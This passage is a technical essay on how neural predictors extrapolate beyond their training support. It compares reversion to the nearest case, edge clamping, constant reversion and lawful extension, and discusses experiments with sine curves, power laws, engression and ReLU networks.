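# How neural predictors behave outside their training data: reverting to the nearest training case or extending the law

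## Training support, physical laws and the ways a prediction can fail

A neural predictor is a function that turns an input into a guess at an output, using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the guesses on a set of examples come close to the recorded outputs, as measured by a loss such as the average squared error. The loss is computed only on these examples, so the function's behaviour on other inputs is a by-product of fitting them. People often ask for predictions on other inputs, such as the effect of two drugs that nobody has given together, the period of a planet on a wider orbit, or the path of a ball slower than any in the training videos. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) describes the behaviour of modern models on such inputs as often unstable and poorly understood.

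Suppose a model trains on many videos of balls, each crossing the screen at a constant speed between 2.5 and 4.0 (in arbitrary units), and learns to continue a video from its first few frames. It is then given the opening frames of a ball moving at 1.0. A person would expect the ball to continue at 1.0, and the model may well predict that. It may also speed the ball up to 2.5, the slowest speed in its training data, or to 3.25, the average. This example is based on a test of video models in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024).

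### What "outside the training data" means

The training support is the region of inputs, or of physical parameters, from which the training examples came. For the ball, it is the interval from 2.5 to 4.0. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) calls a test out-of-support when it can include cases from a region where the training data had probability zero. This is narrower than "out-of-distribution", which covers any difference between the training and test distributions. If most training balls are fast and most test balls are slow, but all of them stay between 2.5 and 4.0, the distributions differ, but the test is not out-of-support. Guarantees on the error exist in that case, provided that no kind of test case is too rare in training, but they do not apply to the ball at 1.0 because it is outside the support.

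A second notion is the convex hull, which consists of the training points and everything between them. For speeds on a line, it is the shortest interval that contains them all. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation as prediction inside the hull and extrapolation as prediction outside it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) uses the same definition.

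The ball at 1.0 is outside both the support and the hull of the training data. Without the training videos at speeds between 3.0 and 3.5, a ball at 3.2 would be outside the support but still inside the hull. A test case can also combine familiar values in a new way. If the small balls in the training set all moved at 2.5 to 3.0 and the large ones all at 3.5 to 4.0, a small ball at 3.9 would have a familiar size and a familiar speed, but the pair would be new. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) test these three kinds of case separately and call them extrapolation, interpolation and composition.

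New combinations can lie inside or outside the hull. Šola and colleagues consider data in which each drug appears only on its own. If the doses run from 0 to 10, the hull of these data is a triangle. A combination of 3 units of each drug lies inside it, while a combination of 8 units of each lies outside, even though 8 units is within the range covered for each drug alone.

Whether a case counts as outside the training data depends on which quantities one measures. A colour frame of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers, and in a space with that many dimensions the convex hull of the training data is nearly useless for separating easy cases from hard ones. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem for points drawn evenly from a ball in *d* dimensions: for large *d*, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull unless the sample holds more than about 2^(*d*/2)/*d* points. At *d*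 = 100, that is about eleven trillion points. Measured in pixels, then, practically every new video is an extrapolation, including one of a ball at 3.0. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that most test points do lie inside the hull in the space of a network's last hidden layer, and that closeness to the training data tracks accuracy better than hull membership does. For physical processes, it makes sense to measure "outside" in speed, size, mass and similar quantities, since the law is written in terms of them.

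### What a law is

A law in this context is a rule that takes the present state of a system, along with any fixed parameters, and returns the next state. Kang and colleagues write it as

z(t+1) ≈ z(t) + δ·F(z(t)),

where z lists the quantities that describe the state, δ is the time between two frames and F gives the rate at which the state changes. For the ball, z holds a position and a velocity. The position grows by δ times the velocity at every step and the velocity stays as it is. Other systems also have parameters that hold still during a run, such as the strength of gravity, and Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PhysWeep*, accordingly write a whole trajectory as a function of the starting state and the parameter. The ball's speed never changes, so it can play the part of a parameter too.

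The rule for the ball does not include 2.5 or 4.0, so a model that has the rule and can infer the speed from the opening frames should treat 1.0 the same way as 3.0. But the training videos do not force a model to learn that rule. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) argues that infinitely many rules agree on the training range and differ beyond it. The choice among them depends on a structural assumption, which is whatever the modeller fixes in advance about the representations of the input and output and the class of functions.

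### Five curves

In a plot of the speed in the generated video against the true speed, a well-trained model's curve stays close to the diagonal, where the two are equal, between 2.5 and 4.0. The behaviours differ in where the curve goes outside that range.

Under lawful extension the diagonal simply continues, and the ball at 1.0 comes out at 1.0.

In nearest-case reversion, a predictor's output resembles that of the closest training example. The purest form is the one-nearest-neighbour rule, which finds the stored case closest to the query and returns its output. *Deep learning* (2021) presents this rule as arguably the simplest nontrivial way to fit every training point exactly. Its predictions form a staircase with one flat step per stored case. With the speeds between 3.0 and 3.5 missing, the staircase has one large jump in the middle of the gap, at 3.25, where the closest case switches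 from 3.0 to 3.5.

Edge clamping holds the output at the value for the nearest edge of the training range, so it stays at 2.5 for every slower ball and at 4.0 for every faster one. Khanbayov and Kurban write the upper half as min(θ, θ_edge), where θ is the true parameter; the corresponding formula for balls that are too slow is max(θ, 2.5). Clamping is a special case of nearest-case reversion. If the training speeds fill the range and only speed varies, the nearest training case to any ball slower than 2.5 is the one at 2.5.

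In constant reversion, the output drifts toward one default value whatever the input. If the default is the training mean and the drift is complete, the model predicts 3.25 for the ball at 1.0. Khanbayov and Kurban use a formula that also covers partial drift. The output is αθ + (1 − α)θ₀, where θ is the true value and θ₀ is the default. It equals the true value when α = 1, equals the default when α = 0, and lies between the two for intermediate α.

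The remaining possibility is that the curve continues outside the training range as a straight line, with the slope it had near the edge. *ANGLE* (2026), a method for predicting angles, includes a version whose output may grow linearly outside the training support. A straight line can be exactly right for the moving ball, because output speed equals input speed, and Netanyahu and colleagues make the general point that a linear function fitted to a linear problem extrapolates. If the fitted slope at the edge is 0.8 instead of 1, the predicted output speed for a ball at 1.0 is 1.3. Errors can be larger when the relation is curved. A ball of mass 2 has a kinetic energy equal to its speed squared, and the straight line that touches this curve at speed 2.5 gives −1.25 at speed 1.0, although kinetic energy cannot be negative and the true value is 1.

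### A copying machine with one dial

A very simple predictor can fail both by copying the nearest case and by returning the mean, though these look like different failures. It stores its training cases and answers a query with a weighted average of their outputs, giving nearer cases more weight. Nadaraya and Watson proposed the method separately in 1964. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) describes the Gaussian version, in which a case at distance *d* from the query gets the weight exp(−*d*²/2*h*²). The bandwidth *h* sets how far a case's influence reaches. Normalising the weights, or dividing each by their sum, makes them add up to one.

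Store only two balls, with speeds 2.5 and 4.0, and ask about a ball at 1.0. The distances are 1.5 and 3.0.

| Bandwidth | Normalised weight of the 2.5 ball | Normalised weight of the 4.0 ball | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 0.534 | 0.466 | 3.20 |

With the narrow bandwidth, both raw weights are tiny, but one is several hundred thousand times the other, so after the division it is almost 1 and the prediction nearly copies that case's output. With the wide bandwidth, the two cases count almost equally, and as *h* grows further, the prediction rises toward 3.25, the plain mean of their outputs.

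No setting of the dial gives 1.0, because the weights are positive and add up to one, so the answer always lies between the smallest and the largest stored output. The same videos and the same averaging give the right answer if the machine instead stores how much each ball's speed changes from frame to frame. Every stored value is then zero, so every weighted average is also zero, and the machine predicts that a ball moving at 1.0 will stay at 1.0.

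Dividing by the total weight also matters. Gaussian-process regression, also known as kriging, starts from a prior value that the modeller chooses and adds a correction from each stored case, without normalising the weights. Far from the data, the corrections fade and the prediction returns to the prior value. With a prior of zero and a bandwidth of 0.5, the two stored balls give a prediction of about 0.03 for the query at 1.0, meaning that the ball nearly stops. With a prior of 3, they give about 2.99. This is also constant reversion, but to the modeller's prior value, which need not resemble any training case.

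Which training case is nearest depends on how distance is measured. Suppose the stored balls also differ in size: one has radius 2 and speed 2.5, the other radius 1 and speed 4.0. The query has radius 1 and speed 1.0. If a unit of radius counts as much as a unit of speed, the distances are about 1.8 and 3.0, and the machine copies the ball at 2.5. If radius counts three times as much, which might result from just a change of units, the distances become about 3.4 and 3.0. The machine then copies the ball at 4.0, which is further from the truth than any slow ball in the training set. Neural networks have no explicit setting for this, and whatever measure of similarity they use results from their architecture and training.

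### Video diffusion models

Many current video generators are diffusion models, which are networks that learn to remove noise. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) describes the standard training method, which adds random noise of varying strength to many examples and has the network estimate each clean original. To generate something new, a program starts from pure noise and applies the network at lower and lower noise levels until a clean result remains. A number called the random seed fixes the starting noise, so a different seed gives a different video. Kang and colleagues first compress each video with a separate network, then run the diffusion model on the compressed version, all frames together. Along with the noise, the model receives the opening frames and a mask that marks which frames they are. Some generators also take a text prompt.

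For a finite set of training examples, the diffusion denoiser with the lowest possible loss has an exact formula. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives it as a weighted average of the training examples, with weights that fall off with squared distance, as above. The noise level acts as the bandwidth. At high noise the formula returns something close to the mean of all the training videos, and as the noise falls it settles on a single one. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) shows that a diffusion model that minimised its training loss perfectly could therefore only reproduce its training set. The paper also notes that trained networks do not do this. They do not reach the exact minimum, and tests are needed to determine whether their deviation from it brings their predictions closer to the physical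 law.

### Why one wrong answer is not enough

Suppose the model predicts a speed of 2.5 for a ball moving at 1.0. Edge clamping would explain this, as would constant reversion to a default of 2.5 or a partial pull towards the mean of 3.25 with α = 1/3. Tests at other speeds can distinguish the three.

| Behaviour | True speed 0.4 | True speed 1.0 | True speed 7.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful extension | 0.4 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
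| Edge clamping | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Constant reversion to 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Partial pull towards 3.25 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

A single summary number, like a single test, can fail to distinguish one kind of failure from another. Schott and colleagues divide the distance between the prediction and the training mean by the distance between the truth and that mean. A ratio of 1 is consistent with a prediction that follows the law, and 0 means a complete return to the mean, so the ratio is good at detecting pull towards familiar values. At speed 1.0, however, all three failures in the table score exactly one third. Khanbayov and Kurban instead vary the parameter over many values, fit the formulas for clamping and for reversion to the results, and check each fit on values left out of the fitting. They accept neither formula if both do badly on those values.

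For a diffusion model, the sweep must vary the seed as well as the requested speed. Khanbayov and Kurban define another kind of failure, a seed-specific default, in which the seed fixes a wrong value and the requested value has no effect. Suppose one seed always produces a ball moving at 2.7 and another always produces one moving at 3.8. The average over the two seeds is 3.25 at every requested speed, which looks like constant reversion to the training mean, even though no video shows a ball moving at 3.25. Running every speed with every seed and examining each seed's results separately distinguishes the two failures.

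## A sine curve and a power law: why training data cannot fix what comes after

Between −π and π, the sine function is hard to tell apart from its degree-9 Taylor polynomial,

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880.

The sine and the polynomial differ by at most about 0.007 on that interval, but they diverge quickly beyond it. At 3π, the sine is zero and the polynomial is about 796.

Aguilar and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers of 256 units on 128 noise-free values of the sine function between −π and π, then tested it between π and 3π. They measured error as the average absolute error divided by the average size of the true values, so a model that always predicts zero scores 100%. With raw x as input, the network's error was 0.3% inside the training range and 155.9% outside it. Its curve continued smoothly past the edge of the training range and then levelled off. An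 identical network given (sin x, cos x) instead of x had an error of 0.3% in both ranges.

They also trained the raw-input network on values of the polynomial. Its error outside the window was almost the same as before, 100.5% against the polynomial and 154.3% against the sine, so its continuation followed neither curve. SINDy, a regression method that builds a formula from a few terms in a library, continued the polynomial with an error of 0.0% when its library contained powers up to degree nine. When it was given values of the sine and the same library, its error was more than 9,999%.

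No representation is right for every process. Representing x as the pair (sin x, cos x) suits the sine but would be a mistake for the polynomial.

### Why the circle works

The pair (sin x, cos x) is a point on a circle of radius 1, and adding 2π to x returns it to the same point. The test value x = 4 and the training value x = 4 − 2π ≈ −2.28 both give (−0.757, −0.654), so the network receives the same input for both. Every test point between π and 3π has the same sine and cosine as a point in the training window, so extrapolation in x becomes interpolation on the circle.

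Even the nearest-neighbour rule would now succeed. If the 128 training points are evenly spaced, every test point is within 0.025 of a training point around the circle, and copying that point's output gives an error of at most 0.025. With raw x, the nearest training point to every test point is the one at π, so the rule would output zero everywhere. The same rule can therefore repeat the edge value or appear to extend the law, depending on how the input is represented.

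Linear regression does even better, because the first of the two features (the numbers computed from the raw input) is the sine itself. Weights of 1 and 0 reproduce the sine everywhere, and two noise-free training points are almost always enough to find them.

### What a test on the window can decide

Suppose a modeller has narrowed the choice to two candidate processes, P₁ and P₂, and wants the data to settle it. Let ε_W be the root-mean-square difference between them over the training inputs, n the number of measurements, and σ the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise on each measured output. Proposition 1 of Aguilar and colleagues concerns any procedure that takes these data and names one of the two candidates. If p₁ is the probability that it names P₁ when P₁ is true, and p₂ the same for P₂, then

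min(p₁, p₂) ≤ Φ(√n · ε_W / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Φ equals one half at zero and climbs towards 1. When the noise swamps the difference between the candidates, the bound is close to one half, and no procedure can do much better than a coin toss on both.

The proof starts with a fixed set of inputs. Each candidate's n predicted outputs form a point in n-dimensional space, and noise scatters the measurements equally in all directions around the true candidate's point. The best possible test picks the candidate whose point is nearer to the measurements, and it succeeds with probability Φ(D/2σ), where D is the distance between the two points. Over random inputs, the average of D² is at most n·ε_W². Since Φ(D/2σ) is concave in D², averaging over the inputs cannot raise the success rate above the bound.

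For the sine and its polynomial, ε_W is about 0.0016. With 128 measurements and noise of 0.1, the bound is about 54%. Raising it to 95% would take about 42,000 measurements. Cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to part of the training data and scores it on the rest, is subject to the same bound because it uses only those data. Assuming that the true process is smooth or has a short formula does not help, since both candidates are smooth and have short formulas.

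But when noise is low, the bound is practically 1, so the proposition imposes no real limit. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of their sine, power-law and boundary-validation experiments. The sine experiment had no noise, so a simple comparison would always have distinguished the sine from the polynomial. The proposition therefore cannot explain the error of 155.9%.

Infinitely many rules still agree on the training range, whatever the noise level. For example, the function max(0, r(x − b)), where b is the right-hand edge of the training window, is zero throughout the window and climbs at rate r beyond it. Adding it to the sine changes no training values, and every r gives a different continuation. Two named candidates may be easy to tell apart, but training a network does not limit the choice to two, so the network's continuation depends on its architecture and training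 procedure.

The sine experiment is also a hard case because the training window covers exactly one period. The data contain no repetition, so a person who saw only that stretch would have little reason to expect the wave to repeat.

### Straight lines in the right coordinates

Most changes of coordinates do not bring the test points back among the training points. Aguilar and colleagues drew 150 measurements from between x = 1 and x = 2, with noise of 0.2, and tested between 2 and 10. The power law x² and the exponential 4^(x−1) meet at both ends of the training interval and differ by only about 0.25 halfway. At x = 10, the power law gives 100 and the exponential gives 262,144. Taking logarithms of both input and output turns the power law into a straight line, and taking the logarithm of the output alone does the same for the exponential.

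| Source of the data | Model | Coordinates | Error on [1, 2] | Error on [2, 10] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | Linear regression | log x, log y | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| x² | Linear regression | x, log y | 3.2% | over 9,999% |
| x² | Network | log x, log y | 1.4% | 83.3% |
| x² | Network | x, y | 1.2% | 85.1% |
| 4^(x−1) | Linear regression | x, log y | 1.1% | 12.8% |
| 4^(x−1) | Linear regression | log x, log y | 3.1% | 99.8% |

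Linear regression works in the matching coordinates and fails badly in the others. Its error inside the training window is also lower in the matching coordinates for both curves, so the training data did indicate which coordinates to use, as expected at this noise level. With either set of coordinates, the network fits well inside the window and fails outside it. Taking logs does not bring the test range inside the training range, since log x runs from 0 to 0.69 in training and from 0.69 to 2.30 in the test. Linear regression extends its line into that range by construction, but the network is not constrained to do so.

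The same difference shows up in TabPFN, a pretrained network for tables of data. It takes the training rows and the test inputs together and predicts the missing outputs without changing its weights. On the sine, its error outside the window was 226.2% with raw x and 0.1% with sin x and cos x as columns. On the power law, the correct logarithms did not help: the error was 85.4% with them and 80.3% without. Aguilar and colleagues explain that TabPFN still clamps its answers to the range of the training outputs, which here ends near 4. That description is slightly too strict, because always answering 4 would give an error of about 90%. The average answer must have been at least 6 for an error of 85.4%, though the true average is 41.

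TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, continued the raw sine with an error of only 8.9%, which fell to 1.0% when it also received the sine and cosine. Given values of the Taylor polynomial instead, it again produced something close to a sine wave, 9.5% off the sine and 99.8% off the polynomial. Pretraining had evidently biased it toward waves, which helps when the process is a wave. On the power law and the exponential, its errors were still 28.3% and 29.6%, even with the matching coordinates.

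A small chemical system separates the contribution of the features from that of the function class. Two substances flow in, flow out and react with each other, and the concentration of each changes at the rate

dx_i/dt = F − B·x_i − R·x_i·x_j,

where F is the inflow, B governs the outflow and R the reaction. Aguilar and colleagues trained models to predict this rate for concentrations between 0.4 and 1.2, then tested them on the rest of the square from 0 to 2. Linear regression on the features 1, x_i and x_i·x_j recovered F, B and R and had an error of 0.0%. A network with the same features had an error of 16.9%, and a network with the raw concentrations 24.4%. The right features alone removed less than a third of the network's error. SINDy, on the other hand, needed only the raw concentrations. It selected three terms and fitted the rates almost perfectly outside the training square, because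 it could form the product of the two concentrations itself. The same assumption can enter through the features or through the function class.

For the function sin x · cos 2x, the ranking of the two models is reversed. With sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x as features, linear regression had an error of about 82% beyond the window and a network 2.5%. The function equals (sin 3x − sin x)/2, and no weighted sum of the four features contains sin 3x, but a network can combine them to produce it. The test points have the same feature values as training points, so the network never has to extrapolate. A flexible network is a good choice when the representation places the test cases among the training cases. Otherwise, the function class itself has to extrapolate correctly.

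### Looking just past the edge

If data inside the training window cannot show which representation to use, a few measurements outside it might. Aguilar and colleagues tested this on the sine curve with four candidates, all fitted by linear regression: sine and cosine features, a degree-seven polynomial, a degree-nine polynomial, and raw x. They fitted each candidate to 200 slightly noisy points between −π and 0, scored it on 100 points between 0 and π, and kept the one with the lowest error. This method picked the sine and cosine features in all 300 trials. Cross-validation within the window picked them in 81.3% of trials and one of the two polynomials in the rest.

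The perfect score came from a validation strip as wide as the training window. In theory, a much narrower strip might be enough. If two candidates separate at a rate of at least r beyond the edge, a strip of width √3·ε_W/r guarantees that their root-mean-square difference on the strip is at least ε_W. In this experiment, that width is about 0.017. But a difference that size can still be too small for a few noisy points to reveal. A strip of 0.02 gave the right choice in only 57% to 69% of trials, depending on the number of points in it, and a strip of 0.04 was still worse than cross-validation. At 0.16, about 5% of the window's width, accuracy was between 77% and 90%, and at 0.64 it was about 99%.

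The method is useful when someone can take a few measurements outside the usual range. However, it only selects from a list of representations, so someone has to put the right one on the list beforehand. Here, the right representation already had the correct period.

### The right map in many dimensions, and the partly right one

When several inputs are periodic, taking the sine and cosine of each places the data on a torus, which is a product of circles. Aguilar and colleagues built test cases by adding 2π to every input, so that their sines and cosines fell in the same region as those of the training data. The hardest target was the product of the sines of all d inputs. They report the result as R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the mean of the true values.

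With four inputs, 81 training points (3⁴) gave an R² of −0.78 on the shifted inputs, 256 points (4⁴) gave 0.66 and 625 points (5⁴) gave 0.99. Six inputs showed the same pattern. Aguilar and colleagues put the requirement for d inputs at about 4^d points, which is 65,536 for eight inputs. By these figures, though, prediction only starts to work at 4^d, and good accuracy on the full product took closer to 5^d. In every case, R² was nearly the same on unshifted test inputs as on shifted ones. The map had therefore turned extrapolation into interpolation, but interpolating among many interacting inputs still takes a lot of data.

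A partly correct map can be worse than none. With four inputs and a target that included their product, the root-mean-square error on the shifted inputs was 0.353 with no map and 0.009 with the full map. Mapping only one, two or three inputs gave errors of 0.503, 0.599 and 0.535. Always predicting the mean would have given 0.246. Because the target multiplies all four sines, a wrong value for one unmapped input makes the whole product wrong.

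A slightly wrong frequency raised the error less. In a test with two inputs, features that oscillated 10% too slowly gave an error of 0.258 outside the training window, compared with 0.008 for the exact frequency and 0.554 for raw inputs. Inside the window, the error was no higher with the wrong frequency than with the right one, so the training score could not be used to detect the mistake.

### Does it count as learning a law?

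When the target is sin x and one of the features is also sin x, the modeller has supplied the law and the network only has to learn which input to copy, so it would be odd to credit it with discovering periodicity. In the chemical example, the features fix the form of the equation, but F, B and R came from the data, as did the exponents when Aguilar and colleagues fitted exoplanet orbits. It seems fair to say that such a model learned the constants after being given the form. Physicists often work this way, assuming a form and measuring its constants.

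A harder test is to assume that a process repeats but have the model learn the period. Aguilar and colleagues tried this on the torus by letting training adjust the frequencies, which started at values spread between 0.1 and 10. With one input, the average error was 0.736, compared with 0.949 for raw input and 0.004 for the exact map. With four inputs, the adjustable frequencies did worse than raw input.

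In another of their tests, the training data did repeat, so a lack of repetition cannot explain the failures. The task was to label each position in a sequence. The correct labels repeated after a fixed period, and the training sequences covered four full periods. They used three architectures and varied how the network received the position. With a sine and cosine of exactly the right period, the error on later positions was at most 0.2%. With the standard sinusoidal encoding, which combines many preset frequencies, it was 98% or more, about what guessing would give, although the error on the training range was zero. A transformer with four trainable frequencies could represent the right solution, but training usually failed to find it. For labels that repeated every 64 positions, its error averaged 66.7% over three runs with a standard deviation of 47.1 points, which fits one success and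 two complete failures.

Periodicity can also go into the network's own units. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proposed a replacement for the usual activation function, the simple nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. Standard choices lead to straight-line or constant continuations. Their alternative, Snake, is

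x + sin²(ax)/a,

where a sets the frequency. A plain sine as activation makes training hard, because its ups and downs create many poor solutions in which training can get stuck. The slope of Snake is 1 + sin(2ax), which is never negative, so the function keeps a periodic part without ever turning back down. On a sine curve, a Snake network continued the wave at the correct frequency and with a slightly wrong amplitude. Ziyin and colleagues also proved that a wide enough Snake network can approximate any well-behaved periodic function along the entire number line. The theorem establishes that suitable weights exist. Whether training finds them is a separate matter.

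In *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022) found that Snake and other periodic activations consistently failed to continue periodic signals, whether or not the frequency was trainable. Training often raised the frequency in Snake networks, so that the units served as nearly linear pieces for fitting the training points. In the simplest experiment, a single Snake unit was trained on data from another Snake unit whose frequency parameter a was 1. Training started from values of a between 0.7 and 1.3, but only a small minority of runs ended at 1, and the rest settled at poorer solutions nearby.

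They had more success with a population of small networks. Each network has its own guess p at the period and takes as input x mod p, the remainder after dividing x by p, which wraps the line into a loop much as the circle does. The program trains all the networks, keeps the guesses that best fit held-out training data and generates new guesses from them. On Belcak and Wattenhofer's benchmark, this method outperformed both the periodic activations and ordinary recurrent networks. So a model can find a period from the data when the window contains several repetitions and the training method searches widely enough, but the modeller still has to assume that there is a period.

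### Noise as a source of information

An assumption need not specify a formula. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, make one about where the noise enters. The usual model, Y = g(X) + η, adds the noise η after the function g has acted, and Proposition 1 above has the same form. Their alternative is

Y = g(X + η),

in which the noise shifts the input before g acts on it. Suppose the training inputs stop at 2 and g is increasing. If the noise exceeds 1 in 5% of cases, then 5% of the outputs recorded at X = 2 lie above g(3). The data already contain information about the function at 3, although no training input was that large.

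Ordinary regression discards this information because it fits only the average output at each input. Engression trains a network to generate random outputs whose whole distribution matches the data. Its loss is

E|Y − g(X, ε)| − ½ E|g(X, ε) − g(X, ε′)|,

where E denotes an average, g(X, ε) is the network's output, and ε and ε′ are independent random inputs. The first term pulls the generated values towards the observed ones. The second rewards spread, without which the network would collapse to a single typical value for each X.

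Shen and Meinshausen prove that when noise is added before the function g is applied, the distribution of outputs inside the training support determines g everywhere outside it, provided that g is strictly monotone and twice differentiable and the noise has no upper or lower limit. If the noise is added after the function, the same conditions leave g completely undetermined outside the support. More noise helps engression because it provides information about g further beyond the edge of the training data. If the noise never exceeded 1 in the example above, the outputs would carry no direct information about g beyond 3.

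Engression was tested on air-quality measurements, predicting nitrogen oxides (NOx) from hydrocarbons (NMHC), with only the lowest quarter of the hydrocarbon values used for training. Networks fitted by ordinary regression gave widely scattered predictions outside that range, and deeper networks scattered more. Engression with the same architectures stayed accurate for some distance beyond the range, then drifted moderately from the data. The theorem does not cover a sine, which rises and falls. The method also relies on noise, so it cannot help with noise-free data, where both models reduce to Y = g(X).

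## Standard networks far from their data: straight lines and constant answers

An ordinary network trained on raw inputs has no guarantee like the one for engression, but its behaviour far from the data is often predictable. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that a common type of network continues in a straight line, so its output can grow without limit. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that outputs approach a single constant. The two groups tested inputs that differed from the training data in different ways, which explains most of the apparent disagreement.

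### Straight lines along a ray

Xu and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with the ReLU activation function, max(0, z). In an MLP, every unit feeds all the units of the next layer. A ReLU unit outputs zero until its weighted input becomes positive, and then its output rises in a straight line. The graph of a network with a single input therefore consists of straight pieces joined at kinks.

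Their Theorem 1 follows a ray from the origin, that is, the points t**v** for a fixed direction **v** and growing t. As t grows,

f(t**v** + h**v**) − f(t**v**) → β·h

for every h > 0, where f is the trained network and β is a slope that depends on the training data and the direction. The slope comes within ε of β once t is of order 1/ε. The theorem assumes two layers, squared-error loss and the "neural tangent kernel regime". This is an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights of a certain scale and learns by gradient descent in infinitely small steps. Individual weights then hardly move during training, and the result is the same as fitting a weighted sum of fixed features.

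The 1/t rate comes from the kinks, which occur where hidden units switch on or off. Along a ray, each unit switches at most once. If its weight in that direction and its bias are independent draws from the same Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the chance that it switches beyond distance t is about 1/(πt), which is 3% at t = 10 and 0.3% at t = 100. The slope therefore hardly changes at large distances, because few kinks remain.

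A finite ReLU network has finitely many kinks, so its output along any direction must eventually become a straight line. In practice, this happens almost immediately outside the training range. Xu and colleagues trained networks in more than 2,000 combinations of datasets and settings. For each network, they fitted a straight line to 100 predictions along each of 5,000 random directions outside the training range, and R² was always above 0.99. For comparison, the best line through a true parabola sampled evenly between 1 and 10 has an R² of about 0.96.

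Their targets included quadratic functions, with training inputs between −1 and 1 and tests as far out as 10. For x², the simplest case, a network that leaves the training range with exactly the right slope continues along the line 2x − 1. At x = 2 this gives 3 instead of 4, and at x = 10 it gives 19 instead of 100. More training data from the same range would not help much. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted x² with networks of twelve hidden units and raised the number of training points from 5 to 150. The error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of usable kinks rose only from ten to twelve. The additional data mostly improved the kinks' positions within the range.

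Networks failed to extrapolate cosines and square roots in the same way as quadratics. With suitable training settings, they correctly extrapolated the sum of absolute values, which is straight along every ray. They also extrapolated linear functions correctly when the training data surrounded the origin. Xu and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that, under the same assumptions, a network converges to a linear target everywhere as data accumulate if the support of the training data contains a connected region with points in every direction from the origin. Errors on linear functions were much larger when they restricted some input coordinates to one sign in training or held one fixed.

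A model that receives the speed of a ball as a raw number between 2.5 and 4.0 fails this condition, since all its training inputs are positive. Subtracting 3.25 from both input and output speeds would satisfy it by putting the origin inside the training range. Without that shift, a ball at 1.0 lies between the origin and the data, where Theorem 1 does not apply. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, analyses the limit in which the training data move infinitely far away while the test point stays near the origin, and shows that the same kind of network is quadratic there instead of linear. It is hard to say how much of this limiting result carries over to a gap between 2.5 and 1.0.

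Theorem 1 is also specific to ReLU. Rocha and colleagues found that a network with the smooth GELU activation diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit is nearly linear on one side and nearly zero on the other. Xu and colleagues found that extrapolation worked when the activation resembled the target. Two-layer networks with the activation z² continued quadratics correctly, but four-layer ones did not, because stacking the layers produces higher powers. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) reports gains from mixing several activation functions in one network, both on polynomials and on simulated parabolic motion and collisions, though the mixture must still include the right function.

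### Graph networks with the curve built in

A graph network handles data made of nodes and links, such as towns and roads. Each node holds some numbers. At every step, an MLP computes a message from each neighbour, and the node combines the messages, usually by adding them. Some graph networks work on graphs much larger than those in training, which is surprising if their MLPs can only extrapolate in straight lines.

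Xu and colleagues explain this with the problem of finding shortest paths. The Bellman–Ford algorithm repeatedly updates the shortest known distance to each node u:

d(u) ← min over neighbours v of [d(v) + w(v, u)],

where w(v, u) is the length of the link. If a node has neighbours at distances 3 and 7, with links of length 5 and 2, its new distance is the smaller of 8 and 9. In a graph network that takes the minimum of its messages, the MLP only needs to add two numbers, which is a linear task. In one that adds its messages, the MLPs have to reproduce the effect of the minimum themselves, and that is not linear. On graphs with new structures and link lengths, the first kind extrapolated well and the second did not. On familiar kinds of graph, the choice mattered less.

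The nonlinear step can also go into the inputs. For bodies moving under gravity, the acceleration of body u is

a_u = C · Σ_v m_v (x_v − x_u) / ‖x_v − x_u‖³,

where m is mass, x is position and C is a constant. Xu and colleagues gave one graph network the masses, positions and velocities. They gave another the same data plus the value of the term inside the sum for every pair of bodies. The extra inputs contain no new information, since they follow from the masses and positions, but the network now only has to add and scale them. It did better on unseen masses and distances. As in the chemical system of Aguilar and colleagues, the modeller had supplied most of the law.

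The training graphs must still vary enough. In one task, a network that takes a maximum over nodes was trained to output the largest number of links at any node. Its errors were higher after training on cycles, where every node has two links and the answer is always two.

### The optimal constant solution

Kang, Setlur and colleagues worked mostly with images, and their central concept is the optimal constant solution. It is the single answer c that gives the lowest average training loss when the input is ignored:

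c* = argmin_c (1/N) Σ_i L(c, y_i),

where y_1, …, y_N are the training labels and L is the loss. For squared error, the derivative of the average loss is (2/N) Σ (c − y_i), which is zero when c is the mean label. If the training balls are spread evenly between 2.5 and 4.0, that is 3.25.

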